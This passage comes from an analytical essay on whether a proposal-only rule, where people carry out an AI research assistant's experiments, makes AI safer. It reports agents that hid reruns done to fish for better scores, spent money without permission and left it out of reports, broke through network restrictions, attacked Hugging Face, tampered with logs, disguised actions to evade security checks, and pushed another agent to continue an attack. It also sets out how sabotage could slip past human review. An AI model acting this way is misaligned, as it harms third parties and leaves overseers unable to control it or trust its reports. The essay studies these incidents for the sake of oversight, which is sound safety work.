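points above average. If the errors vary as much as the ideas do, half of the apparent advantage disappears, and if their variance is three times as large, three-quarters of it does. An assistant that writes 1,000 ideas instead of ten will have a more impressive winner, but the winner will probably also owe more to a lucky error.

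Results also change ideas while a project is under way. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstructed the histories of eight research projects from what the researchers had written or confirmed. One team wanted software that could turn tables into sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. The team began with a network that could either copy words from the table or write its own. With so few examples, the network learned to copy but not to write, so the team kept the copying part and replaced the rest with a language model that could already write. In all eight projects, every change to the idea traced back to an experimental result or a published paper. An assistant that never sees results loses one of these two sources but can still read papers.

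Li and Chen also gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out and a rewrite of it that nobody had tested. The judge saw only the text and preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites may have been better. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a test built from seven machine-learning competitions, compared ratings with results directly. A language model's ratings of how innovative the agents' ideas were did not match how well the ideas performed.

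### Forty-three proposals put into practice

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and found the AI ideas more novel. The new study examined what happened when people carried out such ideas.

The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as bias, coding and factuality. The AI ideas came from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Each participating researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. They could change details such as the data set, but not the proposed method. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They had three months and spent 103 hours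 on average writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table gives the average scores out of ten before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
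| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ones, and scores for AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. AI ideas had led on every measure beforehand and trailed on every measure afterwards, although the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. It was significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

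Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave the AI and human ideas similar marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Researchers made about three changes to each idea in both groups. In six of the AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

The reviewers were also judging different things before and after the experiments. Beforehand, they often assumed that the method would work, and one called a proposal exciting provided that the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had seldom mentioned from a description alone. A reviewer of one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", observed that it did little better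 than prompting the model to show empathy.

This ideation-execution gap, the fall in an idea's rating between its description and its result, is a serious problem for anyone who plans to choose among an assistant's proposals by reading them. But the study doesn't show that a lack of feedback caused the gap. Nobody showed the agent its results and asked for a second idea, and the human experts' ideas held up even though they were also written before anyone had run these experiments. The experts did have years of earlier experiments behind them, and we can't tell from the study whether an AI system would have needed the same experience or only better training.

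The experiment also used an old model and focused on prompting techniques, which are easy to test and describe. A newer model might have a smaller gap, or a larger one on problems that need months of engineering. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models and people carrying out the ideas.

### Returning the results

A developer can give a proposer feedback by granting it execution rights, or people can run the experiments and pass back the results. A follow-up paper, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), came close to separating these two approaches.

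The proposer wrote ideas in ordinary language, and a fixed pipeline did everything else. One program used a language model to turn each idea into a change to existing code, another found free machines, and a third ran the experiment and returned a score. The proposer then received a selection of earlier ideas with their scores and wrote the next batch. Some of the new ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting point, and others departed from what it had tried before.

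Si and colleagues tested their system on two problems. The first was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. After ten rounds, the system's best recipe took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the original code, but human enthusiasts had already got the time down to about two minutes. The second was to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics within a fixed time. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly higher than the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem.

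The most useful comparison for proposal-only assistants tested GPT-5 on the training-speed problem. In one condition it wrote 240 ideas without seeing any results, and in the other it wrote 240 in three batches of 80 and saw the earlier scores between batches. The best idea was clearly better with feedback, and the advantage appeared as soon as the first results came back. Only the feedback differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that seeing results improves a model's ideas, though it covers only one model and one problem.

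The proposer in this experiment gained from feedback even though it could not run experiments itself. Software ran them, but a person could have started each batch and returned the scores. Suppose all 80 experiments in a batch run at once and take 25 minutes, the limit Si and colleagues set. Ten rounds would take a little over four hours. If a person took half an hour to start each batch, the search would take a little over nine hours and reach the same ideas. The evidence therefore supports returning results to the proposer, but gives little reason to think the proposer must also launch the runs.

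People could not take over the coding so easily. In the 2025 study, they spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea. At that rate, ten rounds of 80 ideas would take about 75,000 hours, so an assistant has to write code that people can run without much further work. It also seems to matter which model writes the code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% ran to completion, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. Some ideas may therefore look bad only because they were handed over badly.

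A score also leaves out much of what happened during a run. An agent that runs its own experiments might notice that training went well for 20 minutes and then collapsed, and could try to find out why. Si and colleagues suggest using richer information from the runs in future. People could pass full logs to an assistant that only proposes, but they would have to do it for failures as well as successes, and a busy researcher might not bother with the failures.

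Si and colleagues also tried to train a proposer on the results of its ideas through reinforcement learning. They used Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, and rewarded it for how well each idea performed, with no reward for ideas that failed to run. Its average idea improved, but its best idea did not. At the start, 51 of its 128 ideas for the training-speed problem were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The model had learned to make safe suggestions, which is a drawback if one excellent idea is worth more than many adequate ones.

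Rewarding a proposer for its results would also break LawZero's consequence invariance condition. Showing a model its earlier results as evidence doesn't require such rewards, and it produced better ideas in this experiment.

With experimental feedback, Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas over the ten rounds, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving. Early in the work, models also found ways to raise the score by letting the trained model see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to freeze the scoring code, or the results would have steered the proposer towards more effective cheating.

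### Agents with machines and poor judgement

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an early test of whether agents with plenty of machine time for experiments can produce good ideas in open-ended research. In the test, called InnovationEval, Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and asked them to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The agents had no internet access. Epoch compared their work with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

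Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human-authored method's gain, but it made training much slower and appeared to copy techniques Sol had already learned. It achieved 15% at equal training time, not counting gains outside the task's scope.

Both agents had also repeatedly run nearly identical experiments, which makes it easier to get a good score by chance. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above their mean. The agents' transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, and mentioned them only in passing in its final account, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. An assistant that needed a person to start each run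 would have found it harder to do this, since that person would probably have asked why it was proposing the same experiment again.

Newer models had probably read the paper during training, but they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results, so good ideas alone were not enough either. InnovationEval covers only one invention so far. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

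In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

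Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, read the literature, repaired broken machines and run hundreds of experiments. The human researchers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data sets and dropped them after disappointing results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The agents had started with their most ambitious ideas, so dropping ideas too quickly left them with weaker ones.

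Here feedback made the choice of ideas worse, because the tests were too weak to be informative. If a small test detects a real improvement only 30% of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one failure will drop about seven of every ten good ideas. A researcher who reads the plan beforehand can ask for a larger data set. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent.

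The experts knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been stricter than usual. Two papers are also a very small sample. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, ended in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the result was due to one model or set-up. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress in AI depends on such open-ended questions. Companies may make much of their progress by improving known scores.

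Smaller experiments had similar trouble with execution. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six agents attempt four machine-learning papers, and three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. One recurring fault was that the implementation drifted from the original idea when the work became difficult. Results from such an experiment are weak evidence about whether the original idea was good.

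### Nine hundred and thirty-six studies

A much larger trial ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents published 936 studies on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing early research papers. People at 35 laboratories chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and designs, ran the analyses and criticised each other's work.

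Two of Google's Gemini models then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without information about the authors. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of ten. The agents' papers scored 9.02 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human papers. The human papers scored higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04).

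Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, adds that the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Agents in all the laboratories could run code, so good procedure probably explains more of the rigour than that ability does.

The gap in new ideas looks much wider in a second comparison, which covered research on how models can keep learning without forgetting what they know. About 90% of 166 human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, measure or problem, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. About 76% of the human papers offered a fix that beat the best existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. This comparison favored the human papers, because they had all been accepted at major conferences and the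 agent studies had not been selected this way. Most of the agent studies found a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and went no further.

The AI ratings also deserve some caution because the Gemini models read the papers without running anything. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 set-ups in which a language model judged papers by their text alone failed a simple check that used scrambled words. Such judges can rate a paper highly for its careful phrasing even when the work behind it is poor.

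In the agents' own journal, running checks on a study's data settled far more than reading its text. Reviewers at first read only the text, and they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They then made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections openly mentioned the limitation. Later, an editor turned 276 criticisms into small programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that had looked major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 that had looked minor, so reading had given some idea of which ones mattered. A proposal-only assistant could have written the 276 programs for a person to run.

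Feedback again narrowed the search in controlled trials, where agents that could see each other's scores converged on an idea that scored well early instead of exploring others. Qwen3-30B had similarly settled on its two safe changes. A person who chooses which results to return could in principle keep several lines of research separate, but nobody tested that in these trials.

### Problems with a score to improve

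Agents do better when software can measure their success as a number. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including agents that outdid human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. Another is the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, by Wen and colleagues. Its agents worked in parallel on how to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Software scored the results, and the agents did better than humans in a limited comparison.

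Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated alignment researchers is another such case. The agents had a measurable target and did well, and Anthropic compared them with 28 people. This comparison can show that agents use fast feedback well on an alignment problem once someone has decided what to measure, but not that they would have chosen a worthwhile measure or that a higher score makes a real system safer. It also doesn't show how much agents gain from running experiments themselves, because it compares them with people working on the problem rather than with the same model proposing experiments for people to run. The 28 people also may not have included the few specialists who would have done best.

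A measurable target doesn't guarantee a good idea, since InnovationEval also had one. Karpathy's agent could make progress through small changes that each took five minutes to test, but matching the method in InnovationEval seems to have required a larger step. In *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), ten thousand agents worked on improving the early training of language models. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power, but the groups that tested the claim have not agreed on whether it holds.

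Public records show little sign so far that agents have sped up this kind of discovery in general. METR's August 2026 note *Q* found no clear acceleration in the history of seven optimisation problems, including file compression, chess software and the training of small language models.

### Mathematics, where software can check the answer

METR found an apparently clear acceleration in solutions to the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, although it had trouble establishing how fast people used to solve them. Mathematics is unusually well suited to an AI system that only proposes, because software can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. A model can submit a proof, learn which step failed and try again thousands of times on a machine with no network connection, so it gets rapid feedback with almost no effect on anyone else.

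In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Some of the manuscripts were later withdrawn or revised.

A formal proof shows that the conclusion follows from the statement the software checked. A person still has to confirm that this statement means what the manuscript claims, that nobody had proved it before, and that it was worth proving. Agents did badly on similar judgements in AI research, so even perfect checking leaves a good deal for people to do.

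AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker. Software can confirm that a training script runs, but someone has to train a model to find out whether the method works. A developer could give an assistant very limited execution rights by letting it run small experiments on a sealed machine. The assistant would then get fast feedback on small models, but Si and colleagues caution that ideas that succeed at a small scale may fail at a larger one, and they did not test their own ideas at a larger scale.

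## How much safety the separation buys

A developer that lets only people carry out an AI's proposals loses time, and loses more if busy researchers don't pass the results back. How much safety it gains depends on how the harm would come about. An AI can do harm while it works, by accessing systems it isn't authorized to use or taking resources that belong to others. It can produce harmful output, such as a flawed script, sabotaged code or a misleading result. It can also do harm through the person who reads its advice, by persuading her of something untrue or leaving out what she most needs to know.

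Having a person carry out an AI system's proposals prevents most of the harm the system could do while working, a smaller share of the harm in its output, and almost none of the harm it does through that person.

### Three ways to do harm

An assistant without execution rights can't spend money, delete files or log in to another company's servers. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency it had no permission to use. A proposal-only rule would probably have prevented this, because the agent would have had to ask someone to make the payment, who could have refused.

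This protection has a gap, because a script that deletes a folder will delete it whether a person or an agent runs it. A person may even make things worse, since the script runs with her account's permissions. A developer can limit an agent's account to two folders, while a senior researcher's account might open everything her team owns. To protect other systems, the developer also has to run the scripts with limited permissions, on a machine isolated from anything important. Both precautions work for agents too.

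The agent that spent the cryptocurrency also left the spending out of its report. A person who had made the payment herself would have known about it, so human execution would have made the spending harder to hide. Human execution helps less when the fault is in the work itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high score. Anyone who ran the submission would have seen it work without learning where the code came from. An assistant without access to the original couldn't have copied it, but it could still have submitted code that worked in the test and failed everywhere else.

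Having a person run each attempt makes it harder for an assistant to perfect a cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, found about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task in their test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. An assistant that had to wait for a person after each attempt would have made far fewer attempts, and the person would have seen what it kept trying. Human execution protects less against a back door in code, because the assistant can plant it in one attempt without feedback, and only someone who understands the code can catch it.

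Advice can also go wrong in a simpler way. A summary can omit a suggestion's drawbacks or put it in the most attractive light, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* repeats. Suppose an assistant recommends a training method because it saves 10% of the computing power, but doesn't mention that models trained this way become worse at admitting uncertainty. The person using the assistant runs the experiment and confirms the saving. She now trusts the advice more, but still doesn't know about the drawback.

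A proposal-only rule also makes persuasion more useful to a system with goals its users didn't intend. An agent seeking more machine time might try to take it, but an assistant has to persuade someone to grant it. The developer is still better off with the assistant, because she can see the request and refuse it.

### A script of 2,000 lines

Suppose an assistant hands a researcher a 2,000-line script that trains a language model on newly filtered data. The script has four faults:

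- It deletes old files from a shared folder to make room for new ones.
- It tests the model partly on examples that also appear in the training data, so the score will be too high.
- Its filter, which according to the comments removes badly written text, also removes most examples of someone admitting a mistake.
- It downloads a software library with 50,000 lines of its own, one of which sends data to an outside address.

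She could read the script, skim it or simply press the key.

| What she does | What she has checked | What she has probably missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every line, at 300 lines an hour | The commands do what the comments claim, as far as the code shows; she finds the deletion and probably the overlap in the test data | What the filter removes, and everything in the library |
| Skims it for 20 minutes | The general plan, the file names and the size of the run; she may notice the deletion | The overlap, the filter and the library |
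| Presses the key | Somebody wants this run to start now | All four faults |

Reading every line takes nearly seven hours and still misses the fault an alignment researcher should worry about most, which is in the filter. Every line of the filter can be correct even if it removes the wrong examples. She would discover this by comparing samples of the data before and after filtering. The code would look the same whether the assistant did this by mistake or on purpose.

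If she only presses the key, she makes one decision, which a timer could have made for her. She still benefits, because the run has a definite start, her name is on it, and the script can't change its plan in response to the results unless the choices are already written into it. But the last benefit disappears if the script works like Tallinn's "master" program, which gets each next step from an AI model and carries it out. If she has time to check only one thing, she should check which parts of the script connect to a network or start other programs.

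Suppose a team runs 1,000 such scripts in a year, and five contain serious sabotage. If careful reading catches 60% of the sabotage and skimming catches 15%, the team would run two sabotaged scripts after careful reading, about four after skimming, and all five after pressing the key without reading. Carefully reading all 1,000 scripts would occupy nearly four people full time.

A ten-minute trial on an isolated machine, with copies of the shared folders, would reveal the deletion and probably the attempt to send data out, without anyone reading the code. The team could test an agent's script the same way. Much of the safety people expect from human execution comes from the review and isolation they assume will accompany it, and a developer can require both without having a person start the run.

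Reading each step carefully can also fail if nobody considers the steps together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again. OpenAI warns that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A researcher who runs an assistant's commands one at a time has the same difficulty, especially after many commands. In this case, though, the model had told the user in its comments that it meant to get around the check, so somebody who read them could have stopped it without understanding the code.

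### Older objections to a machine that only advises

Yudkowsky's 2012 answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, focuses on the step where the tool reports its best plan. A chess program can advise a player to move a pawn, but the full reason is a search through billions of positions. A more powerful system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. The user has to take such answers on faith, and after a dozen of them might ask for plans she can understand.

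The designer then has to score explanations, and Yudkowsky argues that the obvious ways of doing so go wrong. If the system is rewarded when its forecast comes true, it may give a patient a hopeless forecast that comes true because she despairs. If it is rewarded for a good outcome, it may tell her something false that leads her to do what it rates as good. If it is rewarded for her happiness, it has a reason to talk her into taking drugs. In each case the system chooses its words for their effect on her, so it is acting on the world even though it never executes anything.

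He did not claim that any of these failures was certain, and he left open whether an adviser might be the best design. He objected that an instruction only to make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody turns it into mathematics. He also admitted he hadn't got far in describing precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI system's suggestion.

One reply is that people can test many things they can't follow. A laboratory can make the protein and see whether it works, and software can check a proof too complex for any reader to keep in mind. Research is therefore better suited to unexplained advice than, say, politics. But a test covers only what somebody thought to check, and nobody would think to check whether the filter in the 2,000-line script had removed admissions of mistakes.

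Another reply is to separate choosing an answer from presenting it. One program could rank experiments without any information about the reader, and a fixed form could list each experiment's cost, expected result and risks. LawZero's Predictor is an attempt to get a similar separation through training. Today's chatbots lack this separation because the same model produces both the advice and the wording, and its developers have trained it partly on whether people approve of its answers. Yudkowsky's objection applies to them directly, and having a person run the experiments doesn't weaken it.

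In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises it, Nick Bostrom suggested that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy and useless questions. For example, a developer might rate an assistant by how often it correctly predicts the results of experiments. If it is right 95% of the time about small variations on old experiments, but only 60% of the time about new methods, it will score best when the team runs small variations. Without lying, it could lead the researchers to spend a year on dull experiments by making the variations sound more promising.

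Something like this happened without any manipulation when Si and colleagues trained a model on the results of its ideas and the model converged on two safe changes. To prevent this, a developer could reward proposals for how much people learn from their results, or not reward the assistant for results at all. People could also set the research questions beforehand.

Bostrom's other worry was that an oracle could make its predictions easier by making the world simpler. Even a system that only answers questions can change the world if enough people take its advice. Branwen gives the example of navigation apps. Drivers can ignore the directions, but when thousands follow the same ones, they change the traffic the app has to predict and can make it worse for everyone.

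Checking answers offers some protection. Bostrom observed that some answers are easy to check, and that people could put more effort into verifying a random sample of the rest. Sampling works well when faults are common. If one script in ten is harmful, 50 thorough checks will almost certainly include at least one harmful script. But if only five in 1,000 are harmful, the chance of including one falls to about 23%. A system that sabotaged only its most important work could go undetected for a long time.

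Armstrong also argues that the best plan a tool can offer may be to turn the tool into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, he adds that the plan need not make this explicit. It could be long and complicated, with this result as a side effect, or it could copy the tool's software into a different system. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Requiring humans to carry out the tool's plans would not protect against that last plan, because it works through people doing what the tool advises.

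One commenter argued that a tool with a finite task would do it and stop. The reply was that a tool could suggest a plan and then stop, but the plan could still create an agent. Another commenter thought that future tools would develop gradually from earlier ones that hadn't turned themselves into agents, and asked when the change was supposed to happen. When pressed for an example, Armstrong claimed only that his argument held for a toy set-up, and said that working out how far it applied to the real world was a much longer project.

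The most realistic version of this worry came from a commenter who thought people would turn a tool into an agent gradually, since every small change "seems like a good idea at the time". This could happen without any scheming. A researcher tired of copying results into a chat window might add a few lines of code to send them automatically, and a month later let the script run the assistant's replies. A proposal-only rule prevents this only if somebody enforces it on the staff as well as the assistant.

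### Who was acting in the incidents of 2026

A proposal-only rule applies to AI systems that do research, but not to those that researchers are training or testing. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 involved both kinds.

In the case closest to ordinary research, OpenAI was evaluating a model designed to work alone for very long periods on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model invented a learning-rate schedule that improved the result considerably. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the contest's instructions, entries go on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions that kept it off the internet and then posting its entry. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions.

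OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. If the model had only been able to propose, a person would have trained the small network and posted the results. That person would have known whether to follow the employer or the contest, so a propose-only rule would almost certainly have kept the schedule private. But OpenAI was also testing what the model would do by itself, and a company that let its assistants only propose in daily work might still have made an exception for the test.

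OpenAI later replayed some internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards missed a few actions, which OpenAI rated low in severity. In one session, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines, for no good reason. In another, it responded to some stuck processes with a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A person would have had no reason to try to get into colleagues' machines, so a proposal-only rule would probably have prevented that. The second case is less clear, because a tired researcher whose machine had frozen might well have run the command if the model had proposed it.

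The July break-in at Hugging Face was different because the agents were the object of the research. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to do so. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for answers elsewhere and, without any person directing them, got into OpenAI's own infrastructure and then Hugging Face's.

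But people had started the evaluation, so somebody would still have launched the same test on the same models even if every OpenAI researcher had used a proposal-only assistant that summer. The company could have extended the rule to the test by having the models propose each command and people type it. If each task takes 200 commands, people would have to type about 180,000 of them for a single pass through the test, and OpenAI would still not know what the models could do if someone else ran them at full speed. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face without making the test useless.

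During the attack, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and stopped. Another agent then told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline. A person asked to approve that step would surely have refused, which is a good argument for requiring human approval before an agent under test leaves its assigned environment. But these agents weren't asking people for approval, and they had already got past the controls meant to keep them inside.

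The incident on 20 September happened during reinforcement learning. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. Apart from one test question, it sent 18 questions, 14 of which included clues from the task. Again, having a person start the run would not have changed the agent's behavior. Reinforcement learning depends on a model taking huge numbers of actions, so nobody could have performed them for it.

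A much broader rule, against using or selling direct-acting agents at all, might have prevented the July and September incidents. A developer following it would have less reason to train models to act for hours without help, and less need to test how such models behave. But it would have to give up building agents, a much larger sacrifice than having people run the experiments an assistant proposes. Safety researchers might still want to test models that could act, since other people could connect them to tools.

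The three cases are too few to estimate what share of incidents a proposal-only rule would prevent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during internal tests and disclosed only 27 of those cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A list of these cases showing whether each agent was helping with research, in training or under test would give a much better estimate. If nearly all were in training or under test, the rule would have made little difference.

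### Time to notice

People work slowly, which gives others time to notice problems. According to Bonta's lawsuit, the agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July. At one minute per action, a person would have needed more than seven weeks of eight-hour days to do the same. Long before then, that person or someone else would have questioned the break-in.

OpenAI had warnings while its agents were working at their own speed. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know what the messages meant. According to the lawsuit, a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and the company mistook the activity for part of a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on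 others. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring led the company to investigate. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

An agent may keep acting even when someone notices a problem immediately. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. According to Business Standard, the failure left staff unsure whether they should have stopped the run. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

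As this delay suggests, the best argument for human execution may be that the work stops until somebody continues it. Confusion among the staff would then hold up the next step, whereas an agent that acts directly would carry on until somebody stopped it. A developer gets this benefit even from a person who understands very little of the script, provided that she is willing to wait when something looks odd. But she can hold up the work only between runs. Once she has started a training run with millions of actions in it, the run also continues until somebody stops it.

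### Records, responsibility and skill

If a person starts every run, the developer can keep a list of who started what, when, and on whose advice, and an investigator can use it to find the proposal that led to a bad result. Agents also leave records, but they may be able to interfere with them. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs. The Straits Times reports that in a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

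A proposal-only assistant can't alter a record that people keep on a separate system, unless it hides the change in a script that somebody runs there. The developer could also log an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't access, and would then give up less safety by letting it act. In either case, a list of approvals doesn't show whether anyone read the scripts. Asking each person to write one sentence about what they checked would make the record more useful, and might discourage them from approving scripts without checking anything.

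Human execution also shows who started a run, but not necessarily who should answer for it. The researcher who launched the 2,000-line script may be the most junior member of her team, with 20 minutes to look at it and no realistic chance of finding the flaw in the filter. Blaming her would protect the managers who gave her so little time. In his lawsuit, Bonta instead tries to hold the company responsible for an attack by its agents that no person directed. He argues that users, outside platforms and other organisations connected to the internet should not have to pay for containing such attacks. If courts accept this, a developer could be responsible for its agents' actions even if no person started each one.

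Starting runs may help researchers stay good at research. Somebody who has seen 50 runs fail will be better at judging an assistant's explanation of the next failure. Branwen doubts that people keep such skill for long. He compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions and no longer know the way, and he expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. He thinks they will eventually cause more errors than they correct.

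His comparison is convincing for a person who only presses the key, since she practises nothing else. It is less convincing for someone who reads the script, predicts the result and then looks at what happened. A team worried about losing its skill could have people design, write and run one experiment in 20 without AI help. They would probably learn more from that than from starting the other 19 by hand.

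## Whether a developer can keep the restriction under competition

A proposal-only rule protects people only while the developer follows it, and it can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose a company requires a person to start every experiment its strongest model proposes. Its managers might repeal the rule when a rival releases a better product, or keep it but exempt five-minute tests, then overnight runs, then repairs to frozen machines, until most of the work is exempt. Researchers might move their projects to a slightly weaker model that the rule doesn't cover. Even if the rule still covers all the work, the people starting the runs might stop reading the proposals.

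Repeal is the easiest of these to notice, because someone has to change a policy. Exemptions and migrating work can be found in the company's records. Habitual approval is the hardest to detect because it leaves the same records as careful approval, but Anthropic has published a good deal of data on it.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the acceptance rate had reached 97% by August 2026.

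Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. To find out how carefully people read, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

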